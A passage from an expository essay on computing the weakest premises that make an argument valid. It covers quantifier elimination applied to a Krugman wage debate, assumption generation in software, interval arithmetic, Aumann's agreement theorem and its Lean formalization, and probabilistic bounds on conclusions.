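Now let *s* = 1, *b* = 2, *dt* = −1 and *da* = −1.5. Employment falls by 3.5/3, or about 1.17. Taxes alone would have reduced it by 2/3, which is 57% of the total, so they are mainly responsible. Yet wages also fall, since *dw* = (−1.5 + 1)/3 = −1/6. If demand had stayed the same, with *da* = 0, wages would have risen by 1/3. Both an example and a counterexample exist, so the verdict is mixed.

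To find the missing premise, leave *s* and *b* free and require the conclusion for every *da* and *dt* that the assumptions allow. Dividing *b dt* < *s da* by *s* gives

$$da > \frac{b}{s}\,dt$$

If *s* ≥ *b*, the fraction *b*/*s* is at most 1. Since *dt* is negative, (*b*/*s*)*dt* is then at least *dt*, so *da* > *dt* and wages rise. If *s* < *b*, there is room for *da* to lie between (*b*/*s*)*dt* and *dt*, as −1.5 lies between −2 and −1, and then wages fall. The weakest sufficient condition on the two slopes is therefore

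$$s \ge b$$

which means that labour supply responds to wages at least as much as labour demand does. When Mulligan and colleagues left the two slopes free, the computer found the same condition. It also produced two others that contradict the assumptions, since "if *A* then *H*" is automatically true wherever *A* is false.

The condition arises because equal falls in supply and demand move wages by the same amount in opposite directions but have different effects on employment. The fall in supply affects employment with weight *b*, and the fall in demand with weight *s*. If *b* is larger than *s*, taxes can cause most of the job losses even though the fall in demand has the bigger effect on wages.

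Mulligan had a stake in this dispute because he had published a book in 2012 in which he blamed labour-market distortions for the economy's contraction, but the algebra doesn't depend on that. It isolates a claim that both sides can investigate with data on how workers and employers respond to wages. It doesn't refute Krugman, who may well have believed something like *s* ≥ *b* about the American labour market.

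### Running times and readable answers

Earlier writers had dismissed quantifier elimination in economics as possible in principle but hopeless on any real computer, because the running time of Collins's method can grow *doubly exponentially* with the number of variables n, roughly as 2 to the power 2ⁿ. That expression is 16 for two variables, 65,536 for four and more than four billion for five.

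Mulligan and colleagues collected 45 theorems from across economics, with an average of 17 variables and 19 polynomials each. Each theorem poses three problems: whether the assumptions are consistent, whether there is an example, and whether there is a counterexample. Of the tools they tried, only Mathematica decided every problem. Its median time was 825 milliseconds, compared with 50 for the algebra program Redlog and under 15 for the SMT solver Z3. But Z3 ran for several days without an answer on a textbook theorem about production functions, which give a firm's output from its inputs. Mathematica and Redlog settled that theorem quickly. Redlog got stuck on a theorem about household purchases that Z3 and Mathematica proved easily.

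The theorems were easier than their size suggests because most variables occur only in low powers and in few of the polynomials. Tools can exploit this with methods other than Collins's. Even on the Krugman example, the first stage of his method ran out of memory after eliminating five of the twelve variables. The order of elimination also matters a great deal. Mulligan and colleagues report that TheoryGuru took less than two seconds on a production-function problem with three inputs, but about eight minutes on the version with four. It spent most of that time finding a good order, and the elimination itself took under nine seconds.

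Later solvers have produced much the same results. In the tests in *DNLSAT* (2024), Z3 decided 132 of the 135 searches and another solver, Yices2, decided 130. All five solvers in *Local Search For SMT On Linear and Multilinear Real Arithmetic* (2023) decided all 28 economics problems with the simplest kind of polynomial. For real-number formulas in general, *Automating Equational Proofs in Dirac Notation* (2024) still describes many as out of reach because of their doubly exponential complexity.

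These scores also measure an easier task than finding missing premises. An SMT solver can decide whether a counterexample exists but doesn't produce a condition such as *s* ≥ *b*. Mulligan and colleagues chose theorems that fit Tarski's framework, so the results don't show how much of economics fits it.

Even a successful computation may produce a condition that nobody can judge. Mulligan tested a claim about the curvature of two-input production functions, found it false, and left the three second derivatives free to find the missing assumption. The resulting condition could be met in two ways. The first was that the cross derivative and one of the other two are zero, and the second was so complicated that he put it in an appendix. The weakest condition allows either, but an economist might sensibly assume only the first, a stronger premise, because people can understand it.

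Sometimes there are several readable assumptions that would each suffice. For example, Mulligan found that when two income tax rates raise the same revenue, workers are not necessarily better off under the lower one. They are better off if people want more of both consumption and leisure as they get richer, or if the total wage bill rises whenever employment does. An author who needs this result can assume that at least one of these conditions holds, which is weaker than assuming either one alone.

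### The conclusion is the weakest premise of all

Suppose readers already accept some premises *P*, and somebody wants to add a premise *Q* so that the conclusion *C* follows. By a basic rule of logic,

$$P, Q \vdash C \quad\text{if and only if}\quad Q \vdash P \to C$$

Any premise that entails the conclusion *C* when added to the existing premises *P* also implies "if *P* then *C*". That conditional itself entails *C* when added to *P*, so it is the weakest premise that suffices. If there are no existing premises, the weakest premise that entails *C* is *C* itself.

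An unrestricted search for the weakest sufficient premise therefore always finds one, but it is never useful. The council's adviser could replace a questionable forecast with "if my other premises are true, the limit is worthwhile", and no weaker premise would work. But anyone who accepts the other premises has exactly as much reason to doubt this one as to doubt the conclusion.

One remedy is to let the new premise mention only certain quantities. The result depends on which ones. In the Krugman example, if the premise may mention the shifts *da* and *dt* instead of the slopes, the weakest sufficient condition, given the assumptions, is *da* > *dt*. But the formula for *dw* shows that this is true exactly when wages rise, so it only restates the conclusion. The condition *s* ≥ *b* does more than restate it, because wages can also rise when *s* ≥ *b* is false, as they did with *s* = 1, *b*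 = 2 and no change in demand.

TheoryGuru's function for suggesting assumptions runs into the same problem. In one example from Mulligan and colleagues, the government taxes buyers, and the conclusion is that the price sellers receive does not rise. The user has assumed that demand slopes down but has forgotten to say anything about supply. Let *D* and *S* be the slopes of demand and supply, so that *D* is negative. When the tax rises by one unit, the sellers' price changes by

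$$dp = \frac{D}{S - D}$$

This is positive, and the conclusion false, exactly when *S* < *D*. The program takes the set of counterexamples and looks at one variable at a time:

- Any negative value of *D* occurs in some counterexample, so no condition on demand alone can rescue the argument.
- The values of *dp* in the counterexamples are the positive ones. Excluding them gives *dp* ≤ 0, which is the conclusion.
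- The values of *S* in the counterexamples are the negative ones. Excluding them gives *S* ≥ 0, the assumption that the user forgot.

The program discards the first two results and suggests the third. But because it looks at one variable at a time, it can miss weaker premises that would suffice. If *S* = −1 and *D* = −2, for example, the sellers' price falls, so the conclusion is true even though supply slopes down. A premise about both slopes would only have to require that *S* be no lower than *D*.

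### Assumptions about a program's surroundings

Software engineers compute weakest assumptions for a practical reason. A program component rarely works correctly in every possible setting, and testing it against every setting condemns components that would be fine in actual use. In 2002, Giannakopoulou, Păsăreanu and Barringer, in *Assumption Generation for Software Component Verification*, presented a method that works out which settings are acceptable. The journal version, Giannakopoulou, Păsăreanu and Barringer (2005), lists three possible outcomes. The component may satisfy the required property in every environment or violate it in every environment. Otherwise the method produces an assumption that describes exactly the environments in which the property holds. If *M* is the component, *E* its environment and *R* the required property, the assumption *W* satisfies

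$$M \text{ and } E \text{ together satisfy } R \iff E \text{ satisfies } W$$

for every environment *E*. Suppose a component opens, writes to and closes a file whenever other programs ask it to, and the property is that it never writes to a closed file. If the component obeys every request blindly, the weakest assumption is that nobody asks it to write before asking it to open the file, or after asking it to close it. Other programs may do anything else they like.

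Here the problem determines which terms the assumption may use. The assumption may mention only the requests and replies that pass between the component and its surroundings, because those are all that the other programs can observe or control.

Işıl Dillig, Thomas Dillig and their co-authors automated the choice of vocabulary in their work on *abduction*, the search for a premise that explains or completes an argument and is consistent with what is already known. Their method looks for a *minimum satisfying assignment*, which gives values to as few variables as possible while making "if *P* then *C*" true whatever values the others take. It then discards those values, keeps the assigned variables free, and eliminates all the others. In the speed-limit argument, with *b* = 3*s* and the conclusion *b* ≥ 10, fixing *s* = 4 is enough, and eliminating *b* gives *s* ≥ 10/3.

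But fixing *b* = 12 would also be enough, and that would lead back to *b* ≥ 10. The smallest set of variables is not always the most useful. Their method lets users weight each variable so that it avoids those they would rather not make assumptions about.

### Begging the question

A second remedy is to demand evidence for the new premise that does not come from the conclusion. An argument *begs the question* if it assumes what it sets out to prove, and philosophers have mostly discussed this fault in everyday arguments. Rushby (2020), in *A Mechanically Assisted Examination of Vacuity and Question Begging*, gives a definition for formal proofs. A premise *Q* strictly begs the question if, given the other premises *P*, it is equivalent to the conclusion:

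$$P \vdash C \leftrightarrow Q$$

Rushby used the proof assistant PVS to show that the definition applies to a premise in Oppenheimer and Zalta's version of Anselm's argument, as Garbacz had noticed earlier. The definition also applies to *da* > *dt* in the Krugman example, but not to *s* ≥ *b*. It always applies to "if *P* then *C*", because anyone who accepts *P* must either accept both that statement and *C* or reject both.

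Rushby has a looser test for premises that the strict one misses because they are stronger than necessary. After routine steps, a proof assistant displays the goal it still has to prove. If the questionable premise just generalizes that goal, he says that it *indirectly* begs the question, because its author seems to have worked backwards from the proof. He also considered condemning every premise that entails "if *P* then *C*", but that would include every premise that completes a valid argument.

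Even the strict test flags some legitimate premises, such as the rule from the earlier example that the bridge closes when the river is high. Once we know that the river is high, the rule is equivalent to the conclusion that the bridge is closed, so it begs the question by Rushby's definition. But someone who hasn't seen the bridge today can still have excellent evidence for the rule, such as years of records showing that the authorities enforce it.

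The philosopher John Barker held instead that an argument begs the question only if a single premise entails the conclusion. He therefore accepted the argument "*p* or *q*; not *q*; so *p*". Rushby objects that once we know *q* is false, "*p* or *q*" is equivalent to *p*. But a hotel receptionist may remember giving the only key to one of two guests without remembering which. If one guest turns out not to have it, the receptionist learns something by concluding that the other does. The argument would be worthless to someone who believed "*p* or *q*" only because they already believed *p*. The logical form is the same in both cases, so no test of form can distinguish them.

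Rushby largely accepts this. He presents his definitions as a way to find suspicious premises, and leaves people to decide whether each one is at fault. His underlying worry is that a premise may be hard to believe independently of the conclusion. He would excuse a premise that its author proposed for conceptual reasons, but condemn one reverse-engineered to make the proof work.

That last distinction counts too heavily against computed premises, since quantifier elimination works backward from the conclusion by design. The condition *s* ≥ *b* was calculated from the conclusion about wages, but economists can estimate both slopes from other periods and countries, without knowing what wages did in the disputed recession. By contrast, the obvious way to find out whether demand fell by less than supply is to look at wages.

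An assumption can still be useful when it is equivalent to the conclusion. With the file-handling component held fixed, the weakest assumption about its surroundings is true exactly when the whole system has the required property, so the assumption meets Rushby's strict definition. But once engineers have computed it, they can check each program that uses the component without analysing the component again.

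## Replacing exact values with ranges

Quantifier elimination finds exactly which values support a conclusion, but it can take too long. Often it is enough to know that the conclusion holds for every value in a range that people are willing to defend, which can usually be shown with ordinary arithmetic. An *interval-valued premise* gives such a range, for example that the fall in speed is between 3.5 and 5 km/h rather than exactly 4.

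### Arithmetic with ranges

*Interval arithmetic*, which the mathematician Ramon Moore set out in a 1966 book, calculates with ranges instead of numbers. Write [*a*, *b*] for all the numbers from *a* to *b*. The rules are:

$$[a,b]+[c,d]=[a+c,\;b+d]$$

$$[a,b]-[c,d]=[a-d,\;b-c]$$

$$[a,b]\cdot[c,d]=[\min(ac,ad,bc,bd),\;\max(ac,ad,bc,bd)]$$

The lower end of [*a*, *b*] − [*c*, *d*] is *a* − *d*, because a difference is smallest when the largest possible value is subtracted from the smallest. Dividing by [*c*, *d*] is the same as multiplying by [1/*d*, 1/*c*], but only if [*c*, *d*] does not include zero.

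The rules guarantee that if every quantity in a formula lies in its range, the formula's value lies in the computed range. Each rule gives a range that contains every possible result of one operation, even when its inputs are ranges computed by earlier operations. Computers store a limited number of digits, so the software rounds the lower end of each range down and the upper end up. With three digits, for example, 1/3 becomes [0.333, 0.334].

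To prove that a quantity is positive, one can compute its range and check the lower end. If the lower end is above zero, the conclusion is robust over the input ranges. If it is below zero, the result is inconclusive, because the computed range can be wider than the true one.

### A vaccination programme

Suppose a city is thinking of buying 10,000 doses of a vaccine (again, the numbers are invented). Let *p* be the probability that a dose prevents a hospital stay, *v* the cost of a stay and *c* the cost of the whole programme. The net benefit is

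$$B = 10{,}000\,p\,v - c$$

Officials put *p* between 0.02 and 0.05, *v* between $4,000 and $9,000, and *c* between $600,000 and $750,000. An adviser who used the middle of each range would report a benefit of $1.6 million. Interval arithmetic gives

$$10{,}000\cdot[0.02,\,0.05]\cdot[4{,}000,\;9{,}000] = [800{,}000,\;4{,}500{,}000]$$

$$B \in [800{,}000-750{,}000,\;\;4{,}500{,}000-600{,}000] = [50{,}000,\;3{,}900{,}000]$$

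The programme pays for itself throughout, but in the worst case by only $50,000. The margin is thin, as the breakdown points show when the other two quantities keep their ranges:

| Quantity | Range assumed | The conclusion fails once the quantity can go |
|---|---|---|
| *p* | 0.02 to 0.05 | below 0.01875 |
| *v* | $4,000 to $9,000 | below $3,750 |
| *c* | $600,000 to $750,000 | above $800,000 |

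As with the speed limit, smaller shortfalls can add up. If *p* and *v* can both fall 4% below their ranges, the programme can lose $12,720.

The worst case depends only on the lower ends of *p* and *v* and the upper end of *c*, so the officials can drop the other three bounds. The conclusion requires only that *p* is at least 0.02, *v* is at least $4,000 and *c* is at most $750,000. A critic who thinks 0.05 is far too optimistic for *p* can still accept the conclusion. But a range doesn't show how likely its values are, so an official who sees a 5% chance that *p* is below 0.01875 needs a method that assigns probabilities to premises.

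### When a quantity appears twice

Any number minus itself is zero. But if *x* lies between 0 and 1, the rule for subtraction gives

$$x - x \in [0,1]-[0,1] = [-1,\,1]$$

because it allows the first *x* to be 0 while the second is 1. This is the *dependency problem*. The guarantee still holds, since [−1, 1] does contain zero, but the answer is useless.

This problem can prevent the rules from proving a true conclusion. Suppose the vaccine's manufacturer takes 5% of the savings, so that *B* = 10,000*pv* − 500*pv* − *c*. The lower end is now 800,000 − 225,000 − 750,000 = −175,000, a loss of $175,000. That figure combines the smallest possible savings with the manufacturer's share of the largest possible savings. Collecting terms first gives *B* = 9,500*pv* − *c*, and the lower end becomes a gain of $10,000. When each variable appears only once, as in this formula and the original one, the computed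 range is exact apart from rounding.

Many formulas can't be tidied up like this, but *monotonicity* may help. If *B* always rises as *p* rises, its lowest value is at the lower end of *p*. We can prove that *B* rises by using interval arithmetic to bound its slope. The slope of *B* in *p* is 10,000*v* − 500*v*, which interval arithmetic bounds between 35.5 million and 88 million. The true range is narrower, from 38 million to 85.5 million, but we only need the slope to be positive. A similar calculation shows that *B* rises with *v*, and *B* falls as *c* rises. So the worst case is at *p* = 0.02, *v* = $4,000 and *c* = $750,000, where the original formula also gives $10,000.

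Another remedy is *subdivision*, which cuts a range into pieces and computes with each piece separately. If *x* lies in a piece one tenth wide, the rules put *x* − *x* in [−0.1, 0.1], and narrower pieces give tighter bounds. The drawback is that the number of combinations multiplies with each variable, so cutting the ranges of six variables into ten pieces each produces a million boxes.

*Taylor models*, which Martin Berz and Kyoko Makino developed in the 1990s, replace a function with a polynomial plus a small range that covers the error. For *x* between 0 and 0.1,

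$$e^x \in 1 + x + \tfrac12x^2 + [0,\;0.0002]$$

Subtracting *x* cancels the middle term exactly, so *eˣ* − *x* lies in [1, 1.0052], which is almost the true range. The plain rules give [0.9, 1.1052], about forty times as wide.

### Combinations that cannot happen

Ranges for several quantities form a box that includes every combination of their values, even impossible ones. Suppose officials cannot rule out a *p* as low as 0.01 in the original formula for *B*. The worst case in the larger box is a loss of $350,000, with *p* at 0.01 and *v* at $4,000. But perhaps *p* drops below 0.02 only in years when hospitals admit just the sickest patients, whose stays cost at least $8,000 each. Then that combination never occurs, and the true worst case is again a gain of $50,000.

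If the conclusion holds throughout the box, it holds for every combination of values that can occur, because the box contains them all. A failure somewhere in the box may involve only combinations that can't occur. Excluding those combinations requires an extra premise, in this case about hospital admissions, which must itself be justified. It makes sense to test the whole box first, since a conclusion that holds there doesn't depend on how the quantities are related.

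### Letting a proof assistant do the arithmetic

Software for interval arithmetic can have bugs. Guillaume Melquiond's CoqInterval, a library for the proof assistant Rocq (formerly Coq), removes most of this risk by producing a formal proof of each bound. In one example in its documentation, the library proves that √(1 − *x*) is at most 3/2 for every *x* from −1 to 1. This holds because 1 − *x* lies between 0 and 2, so its square root is below 1.415. For harder problems, the user can ask for subdivision, slopes or Taylor models. The library also handles exponentials, logarithms and sines, which Tarski's theorem on quantifier elimination does not cover.

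CoqInterval's rules have been formally proved correct, and each calculation can run inside Rocq, so the user has to trust only Rocq and its standard axioms. Calculation inside a proof assistant is slow, so newer versions can use the processor's own arithmetic, but the proof then also depends on axioms about how that arithmetic behaves.

The largest use so far is in geometry. Kepler conjectured in 1611 that no arrangement of equal balls fills more than about 74% of space, the share filled by a grocer's stack of oranges. Thomas Hales announced a proof in 1998, but it relied on so much computation that the referees could not certify all of it. He then led the Flyspeck project, which completed a formal proof in 2014. *A formal proof of the Kepler conjecture* (Hales et al., 2017) explains that the argument needs several hundred nonlinear inequalities, many of them in six variables representing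 the edge lengths of a tetrahedron. Each inequality has to hold for every length the edges can take within certain limits, so the ranges here describe actual variation rather than uncertainty about an exact value.

Alexey Solovyev wrote a tool for the proof assistant HOL Light that combines interval arithmetic with Taylor approximations, subdivision and monotonicity. Dividing the domains turned the several hundred inequalities into more than 23,000, and checking them took about 5,000 processor-hours. The project ran these checks in separate sessions and proved another part of the argument in Isabelle. The main theorem therefore takes the inequalities and the Isabelle result as hypotheses, and someone has to confirm that these hypotheses match the statements proved elsewhere.

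Ranges are harder to keep narrow when a system changes over time. In 1963 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz published three equations for a simplified model of convection in a heated fluid. Around 2000, Warwick Tucker proved that their solutions are chaotic, using a program that follows whole regions of starting points at once. Enclosing a moving region in a new box at every step adds points that aren't in the region, and the Lorenz equations drive nearby points apart, so the boxes soon become too large to be useful.

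*A Verified ODE Solver and the Lorenz Attractor* (Fabian Immler, 2018) certifies Tucker's computations with a solver verified in Isabelle. The solver uses *affine arithmetic* instead of plain boxes. This records how quantities depend on shared sources of uncertainty, so *x* − *x* comes out as zero. The solver also splits regions that grow too large. The computation covers how trajectories return to a certain region and how the flow stretches the distances between them. It assumes the equations, with exact values for their three constants, and Tucker's separate analysis of the motion near the origin, which Immler did not formalize. The calculation was too heavy for Isabelle's kernel, so Immler ran it as compiled code that Isabelle generated from the verified definitions. Relying on the result therefore also means trusting the code generator and the compiler.

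### Aumann's theorem and almost-common knowledge

A range can also replace an exact claim about what people know. In 1976 the economist Robert Aumann proved that two people who start from the same probabilities cannot "agree to disagree". Suppose Alice and Bob have a *common prior*, meaning they assigned the same probabilities to everything before either learned anything, and each has since received different information. If it is now *common knowledge* that Alice gives an event *E* probability *a* and Bob gives it probability *b*, then *a* = *b*. Common knowledge means that both know it, both know that both know it, and so on without end.

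The proof represents information by dividing the possible states of the world into cells. Alice knows which of her cells contains the true state but not which state in that cell it is, and Bob has his own cells. Let *M* be the smallest set containing the true state that consists of whole cells of Alice's and also of whole cells of Bob's. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Common Knowledge* proves that a proposition is common knowledge exactly when it is true throughout *M*. So Alice's probability for *E* must be *a* in each of her cells *K* inside *M*. This means that *P*(*E* ∩ *K*) = *a P*(*K*), and adding up over these cells gives

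$$P(E\cap M) = a\,P(M), \quad\text{so}\quad P(E \mid M) = a$$

The same sum over Bob's cells gives *P*(*E* | *M*) = *b*. Therefore *a* = *b*.

The premises of Aumann's agreement theorem are very strong. When a reader asked whether two people could use the theorem to settle real disputes, Aaronson replied in *50 Years of Aumann's Agreement Theorem* that they need a shared prior, perfect honesty and rationality, and knowledge of all this "ad infinitum". He wondered how often that happens.

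In 1989 Dov Monderer and Dov Samet replaced knowledge with a matter of degree. From here on, let *p* be any probability. A person *p-believes* something if they give it a probability of at least *p*. Something is *common p-belief* if everyone *p*-believes it, everyone *p*-believes that everyone does, and so on. Monderer and Samet proved that if *a* and *b* are common *p*-belief, then

$$|a-b| \le 2(1-p)$$

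If *p* is 0.95, Alice's and Bob's probabilities can differ by at most ten percentage points. As *p* approaches 1, the bound shrinks to zero, which recovers Aumann's conclusion. If *p* is 0.5 or less, the bound is at least 1 and rules nothing out, since two probabilities can never differ by more than 1.

The proof resembles Aumann's. In place of *M* it uses an event *C* to which both people give a probability of at least *p* whenever it occurs. Let *U* be the union of those of Alice's cells that overlap *C*. Her probability for *E* is *a* in each of them, and *C* makes up some fraction *t* of the probability of *U*, with *t* at least *p*. So

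$$a = t\,P(E\mid C) + (1-t)\,P(E\mid U \setminus C)$$

The two probabilities on the right differ by at most 1, so *a* is within 1 − *p* of *P*(*E* | *C*). The same is true of *b*, so *a* and *b* differ by at most 2(1 − *p*). Zvika Neeman halved this bound to 1 − *p* in 1996. By the equation above, both *a* and *b* lie between *p P*(*E* | *C*) and *p P*(*E* | *C*) + 1 − *p*, a range 1 − *p* wide.

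The probabilities can also be ranges. If it is common knowledge that Alice's probability lies between 0.30 and 0.35 and Bob's between 0.33 and 0.40, they differ by at most 0.10. The ranges must also overlap, because *P*(*E* | *M*) is an average of Alice's possible probabilities and also of Bob's, so it lies in both ranges. *Delta-Epsilon-Common Knowledge and Quantitative Agreement Theorems* (Pawlowitsch, Schrott and Toneian, 2026) extends this to approximate common knowledge. It uses two tolerances, one limiting how far an event may be from one that each person can recognise, and the other limiting how often the event may occur while the supposedly known claim is false. The bound on disagreement depends on these tolerances and on the widths of the ranges. It also applies to continuous quantities and to people who communicate over a noisy channel.

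### What the Lean version added

Chen, Eltschig, Kominers and colleagues formalized Aumann's theorem in *We Can't Agree to Disagree, Formally* (2026), whose subtitle mentions "assumption accounting" in Lean. AxiomProver, an AI system from Axiom Math, wrote proofs of Aumann's original theorem and a version for *p*-belief. The files are in Axiom Math's public repository, *Agree to Disagree*. People cleaned up the proof of the original theorem but left the *p*-belief proof as AxiomProver produced it.

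Lichtenberg (2026), in the *Fortune* article *Economists have been teaching an unproven proof for 50 years*, reports that the system flagged an assumption that Aumann had stated but never proved, but does not identify the assumption. According to Scott Kominers, one of the paper's co-authors, the proof relied on structures that nobody taught, though the colleagues he consulted were not surprised and supposed that Aumann knew this. The step may be something like the claim that *M* divides exactly into Alice's cells and also into Bob's, which a lecturer can skip but which must be proved in Lean. A missing detail does not make a theorem false, or even unproven, and Giacomo Bonanno's open textbook *Game Theory* (2015) already gave a proof in an appendix.

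Aaronson asked what anyone had learned from the formalization, since experts have understood for half a century that the theorem needs a common prior. A commenter on his blog, Michael Frank Martin, answered that the theorem doesn't need a full common prior. It is enough for Alice's and Bob's priors to agree on the probability of *E* given *M*.

He is right about the logic, because the proof above uses the prior for nothing else. But given the other premises, Alice's value for that number is *a* and Bob's is *b*, so the weaker premise amounts to *a* = *b*. This is the conclusion, so the premise begs the question by Rushby's strict definition. A common prior assumes much more, but someone could have a reason to believe in it without knowing what Alice and Bob now think about *E*. For example, both may have learned the odds from the same records.

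Yang and Brandenburger (2026), in *Conditional Probability Spaces and the Structure of Agreement*, propose a premise that lies between the two. Alice and Bob need to share probabilities only on the smallest event that contains the true state and that both of them could have as information, but there they must agree about everything, not just *E*. Yang and Brandenburger also drop the division into cells, but they add two premises: each person must be certain of their own probabilities, and anything a person is certain of must count as part of their information. They do not claim that this list is minimal.

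They show with an example why a common prior alone is not enough. The state can be *a*, *b*, *c* or *d*. Alice and Bob both start out certain that it is *d*, but it is actually *b*. Alice learns that the state is *b* or *c* and becomes certain that it is *b*. Bob learns that it is *a*, *b* or *c* and becomes certain that it is *c*. Alice gives *b* a probability of 1 and Bob gives it 0, and each is certain of this, certain that the other is certain of it, and so on. Aumann's version excludes such cases by requiring that what people learn had a positive probability beforehand. Here that probability was zero, so their shared prior did not limit what either could believe after learning that *d* was false.

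## Bounding a conclusion whose premises are only probable

The vaccination programme breaks even if each dose has at least a 0.01875 chance of preventing a hospital stay, a stay costs at least $4,000 and the programme costs at most $750,000. Suppose an official thinks there is a 5% chance that the first premise is false, a 2% chance that the second is and a 1% chance that the third is. The chance that at least one is false is then at most 8%, the sum of the three, so she can be at least 92% sure that the programme breaks even.

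### Adding up the doubts

Call the probability that a statement is false its *improbability*. In a valid argument, the improbability of the conclusion *C* is at most the sum of the improbabilities of the premises *A*₁ to *Aₙ*:

$$P(\neg C) \;\le\; P(\neg A_1) + P(\neg A_2) + \dots + P(\neg A_n)$$

Because the argument is valid, *C* can be false only if at least one premise is false. So *P*(¬*C*) is at most the probability that at least one premise is false. That probability is at most the sum on the right, because the sum counts each case once for every premise that is false in it.

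The proof holds however the premises are related, so they need not be independent. The result is usually associated with the philosopher Ernest Adams, though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Probability* (2013) credits it to Patrick Suppes, who established it in 1966.

With ten premises that are each 98% likely, the improbabilities add up to 0.20, so the conclusion is at least 80% likely. With twenty premises that are each 95% likely, the improbabilities add up to 1, so the guaranteed minimum, or *floor*, is zero. If the premises were independent, the probability that all of them were true would be 82% for the ten and 36% for the twenty.

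A floor of zero means only that the argument guarantees nothing about the conclusion's probability, which may still be high. But it can also be zero. In a lottery with twenty tickets and exactly one winner, each of the premises "ticket 1 loses", "ticket 2 loses" and so on is 95% likely, yet together they entail that every ticket loses, which is certainly false. More generally, if the premises are consistent and the argument needs all of them, some assignment of probabilities makes the conclusion's improbability equal to the sum of the premises' improbabilities, or to 1 if the sum is greater.

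### Raising the floor

A weaker premise is at least as probable as the one it replaces, so weakening can raise the floor on the conclusion's probability. The council's original premise, that the average speed falls by exactly 4 km/h, has almost no chance of being true, so the floor for the original argument is zero. With the weaker premises, a fall of at least 3.5 km/h (90% probable) and at least 3 injuries per km/h (80% probable), the floor is 70%.

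These premises are still stronger than necessary, since 3.5 times 3 is 10.5 and the council requires only 10. The adviser can therefore weaken either one. Lowering the required fall in speed to 10/3 km/h might raise that premise's probability from 90% to 92%, and the floor to 72%. Lowering the injuries per km/h to 2.86 might raise the other premise's probability from 80% to 86%, and the floor to 76%. The second change is better if those probabilities are right, which depends on the evidence about drivers and accidents, not on the algebra.

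Deleting an unused premise also raises the floor. If the adviser's list includes the premise that traffic volume stays constant, at 85%, the sum rule gives a floor of only 55%. Deleting that premise raises the floor to 70% by removing 15 points of doubt that should not have been counted. The conclusion was already at least 70% likely because it follows from the other premises.

### Premises that back one another up

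Sometimes an argument could survive the loss of any one premise but not of several. Adams and Levine (1975), in *On the Uncertainties Transmitted from Premises to Conclusions in Deductive Inferences*, worked out a better bound for such arguments. They call a set of premises *essential* if the conclusion no longer follows when the whole set is removed. It is *minimal* if no smaller part of it is essential. Each premise gets a weight *wᵢ*, which is 1 divided by the size of the smallest minimal essential set that contains it, or 0 if there is no such set. Then

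$$P(\neg C) \;\le\; w_1P(\neg A_1) + \dots + w_nP(\neg A_n)$$

To see why, suppose *C* is false. The true premises cannot entail it, so the false ones form an essential set, which contains some minimal essential set *E*. If *E* has *k* members, each has a weight of at least 1/*k*, so the weights of the false premises add up to at least 1. The right-hand side is the expected total weight of the false premises, so it is at least the probability that *C* is false.

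Suppose three gauges are each 90% likely to be right, and the conclusion is that at least two of them are. Any two of the premises form a minimal set that entails this, so the conclusion's improbability is at most 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2. Using all three premises gives a tighter bound. The conclusion fails only if at least two gauges are wrong, so each premise has weight 1/2, and the weighted sum of their improbabilities is 0.15. This bound can't be improved, because there might be, for each pair, a 5% chance that only those two gauges are wrong, and an 85% chance that all three are right.

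The gain grows with the number of premises. In one of Adams and Levine's examples, a telephone survey records 1,000 people as Democrats, and each record has a 2% chance of being wrong. The conclusion is that more than 900 of them are Democrats. The unweighted sum of the improbabilities is 20, which is above 1 and so gives no useful bound. But the conclusion is false only if at least 100 records are wrong, so each premise has weight 1/100. The weighted sum is 0.2, and the conclusion is at least 80% likely.

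Most people would be far more confident than that because they would be relying on independence. If errors in the survey are independent, 100 of them will practically never occur together. For the three gauges, independence cuts the improbability from 0.15 to 0.028. Adams and Levine treat independence as an empirical claim, and they call an argument *deceptively deductive* if it looks like pure logic but is persuasive because of that claim. For example, if there are ten objects and each of the 45 statements that two of them are identical is 90% likely, these premises guarantee only a 50% probability that all ten are the same object. In a model where errors are independent and every way of grouping the objects is equally likely beforehand, reports of these statements that are right just two thirds of the time would make the same conclusion at least 98% likely.

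Adams and Levine leave out conditionals whose probability is a conditional probability. For example, "if the river is high, the bridge is closed" might be 99% likely in the sense that the bridge is closed in 99% of the cases when the river is high. Classical logic allows the step from this premise to "if the river is high and the barrier is broken, the bridge is closed". But if the barrier is broken in exactly the 1% of cases when the bridge stays open, the premise is 99% likely and the conclusion has probability 0. *Certain and Uncertain Inference with Indicative Conditionals* (2022) rejects this step when premises are uncertain. The theorem does apply if "if *A* then *B*" means only "*A* is false or *B* is true".

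Some arguments are uncertain because of a step rather than a premise, as when a pollster generalizes from a sample. To use the theorem, the pollster has to turn the step into a premise, such as "the sample is typical", and give it a probability. Kyburg (2013), in *Uncertain Inferences and Uncertain Conclusions*, agrees that this is always possible in principle, but objects that people don't argue this way and that it takes a lot of computation. Both objections are reasonable, but critics can at least examine a premise that has been stated.

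### The tightest bounds

Adams and Levine derived their weights from *linear programming*, a method for finding the largest or smallest value of a weighted sum of unknowns when other weighted sums of those unknowns are fixed or bounded. It gives the tightest possible upper and lower bounds on the conclusion's probability. George Boole posed the problem in 1854, Theodore Hailperin restated it as a linear program in 1965, and Nils Nilsson introduced it to computer scientists in 1986.

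Hooker (2019), in *A Brief Tour of Logic and Optimization*, gives a small example. *A* has probability 0.9, *A* → *B* has 0.8 and *B* → *C* has 0.4, and we want the probability of *C*. Each of the three letters can be true or false, so there are eight combinations. Let *p*₁₁₀ be the unknown probability that *A* and *B* are true and *C* is false, and so on for the others. The program is:

$$\begin{aligned}
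\text{minimize or maximize}\quad & p_{001}+p_{011}+p_{101}+p_{111}\\
\text{subject to}\quad & p_{000}+p_{001}+p_{010}+p_{011}=0.1\\
& p_{100}+p_{101}=0.2\\
& p_{010}+p_{110}=0.6\\
& \text{all eight add up to 1, and none is negative}
\end{aligned}$$

The first line adds up the probabilities of the combinations in which *C* is true, and each of the next three does the same for the combinations in which one of the premises is false. For example, *A* → *B* is false only when *A* is true and *B* is false, which has a probability of 1 − 0.8. These constraints put the probability of *C* between 0.1 and 0.4. The lower bound is the one from the sum theorem, 1 − (0.1 + 0.2 + 0.6), and it is reached when *p*₀₀₀ = 0.1, *p*₁₀₀ = 0.2, *p*₁₁₀ = 0.6 and *p*₁₁₁ = 0.1. The upper bound, which the sum theorem does not give, holds because *C* implies *B* → *C* and so cannot be more probable than it.

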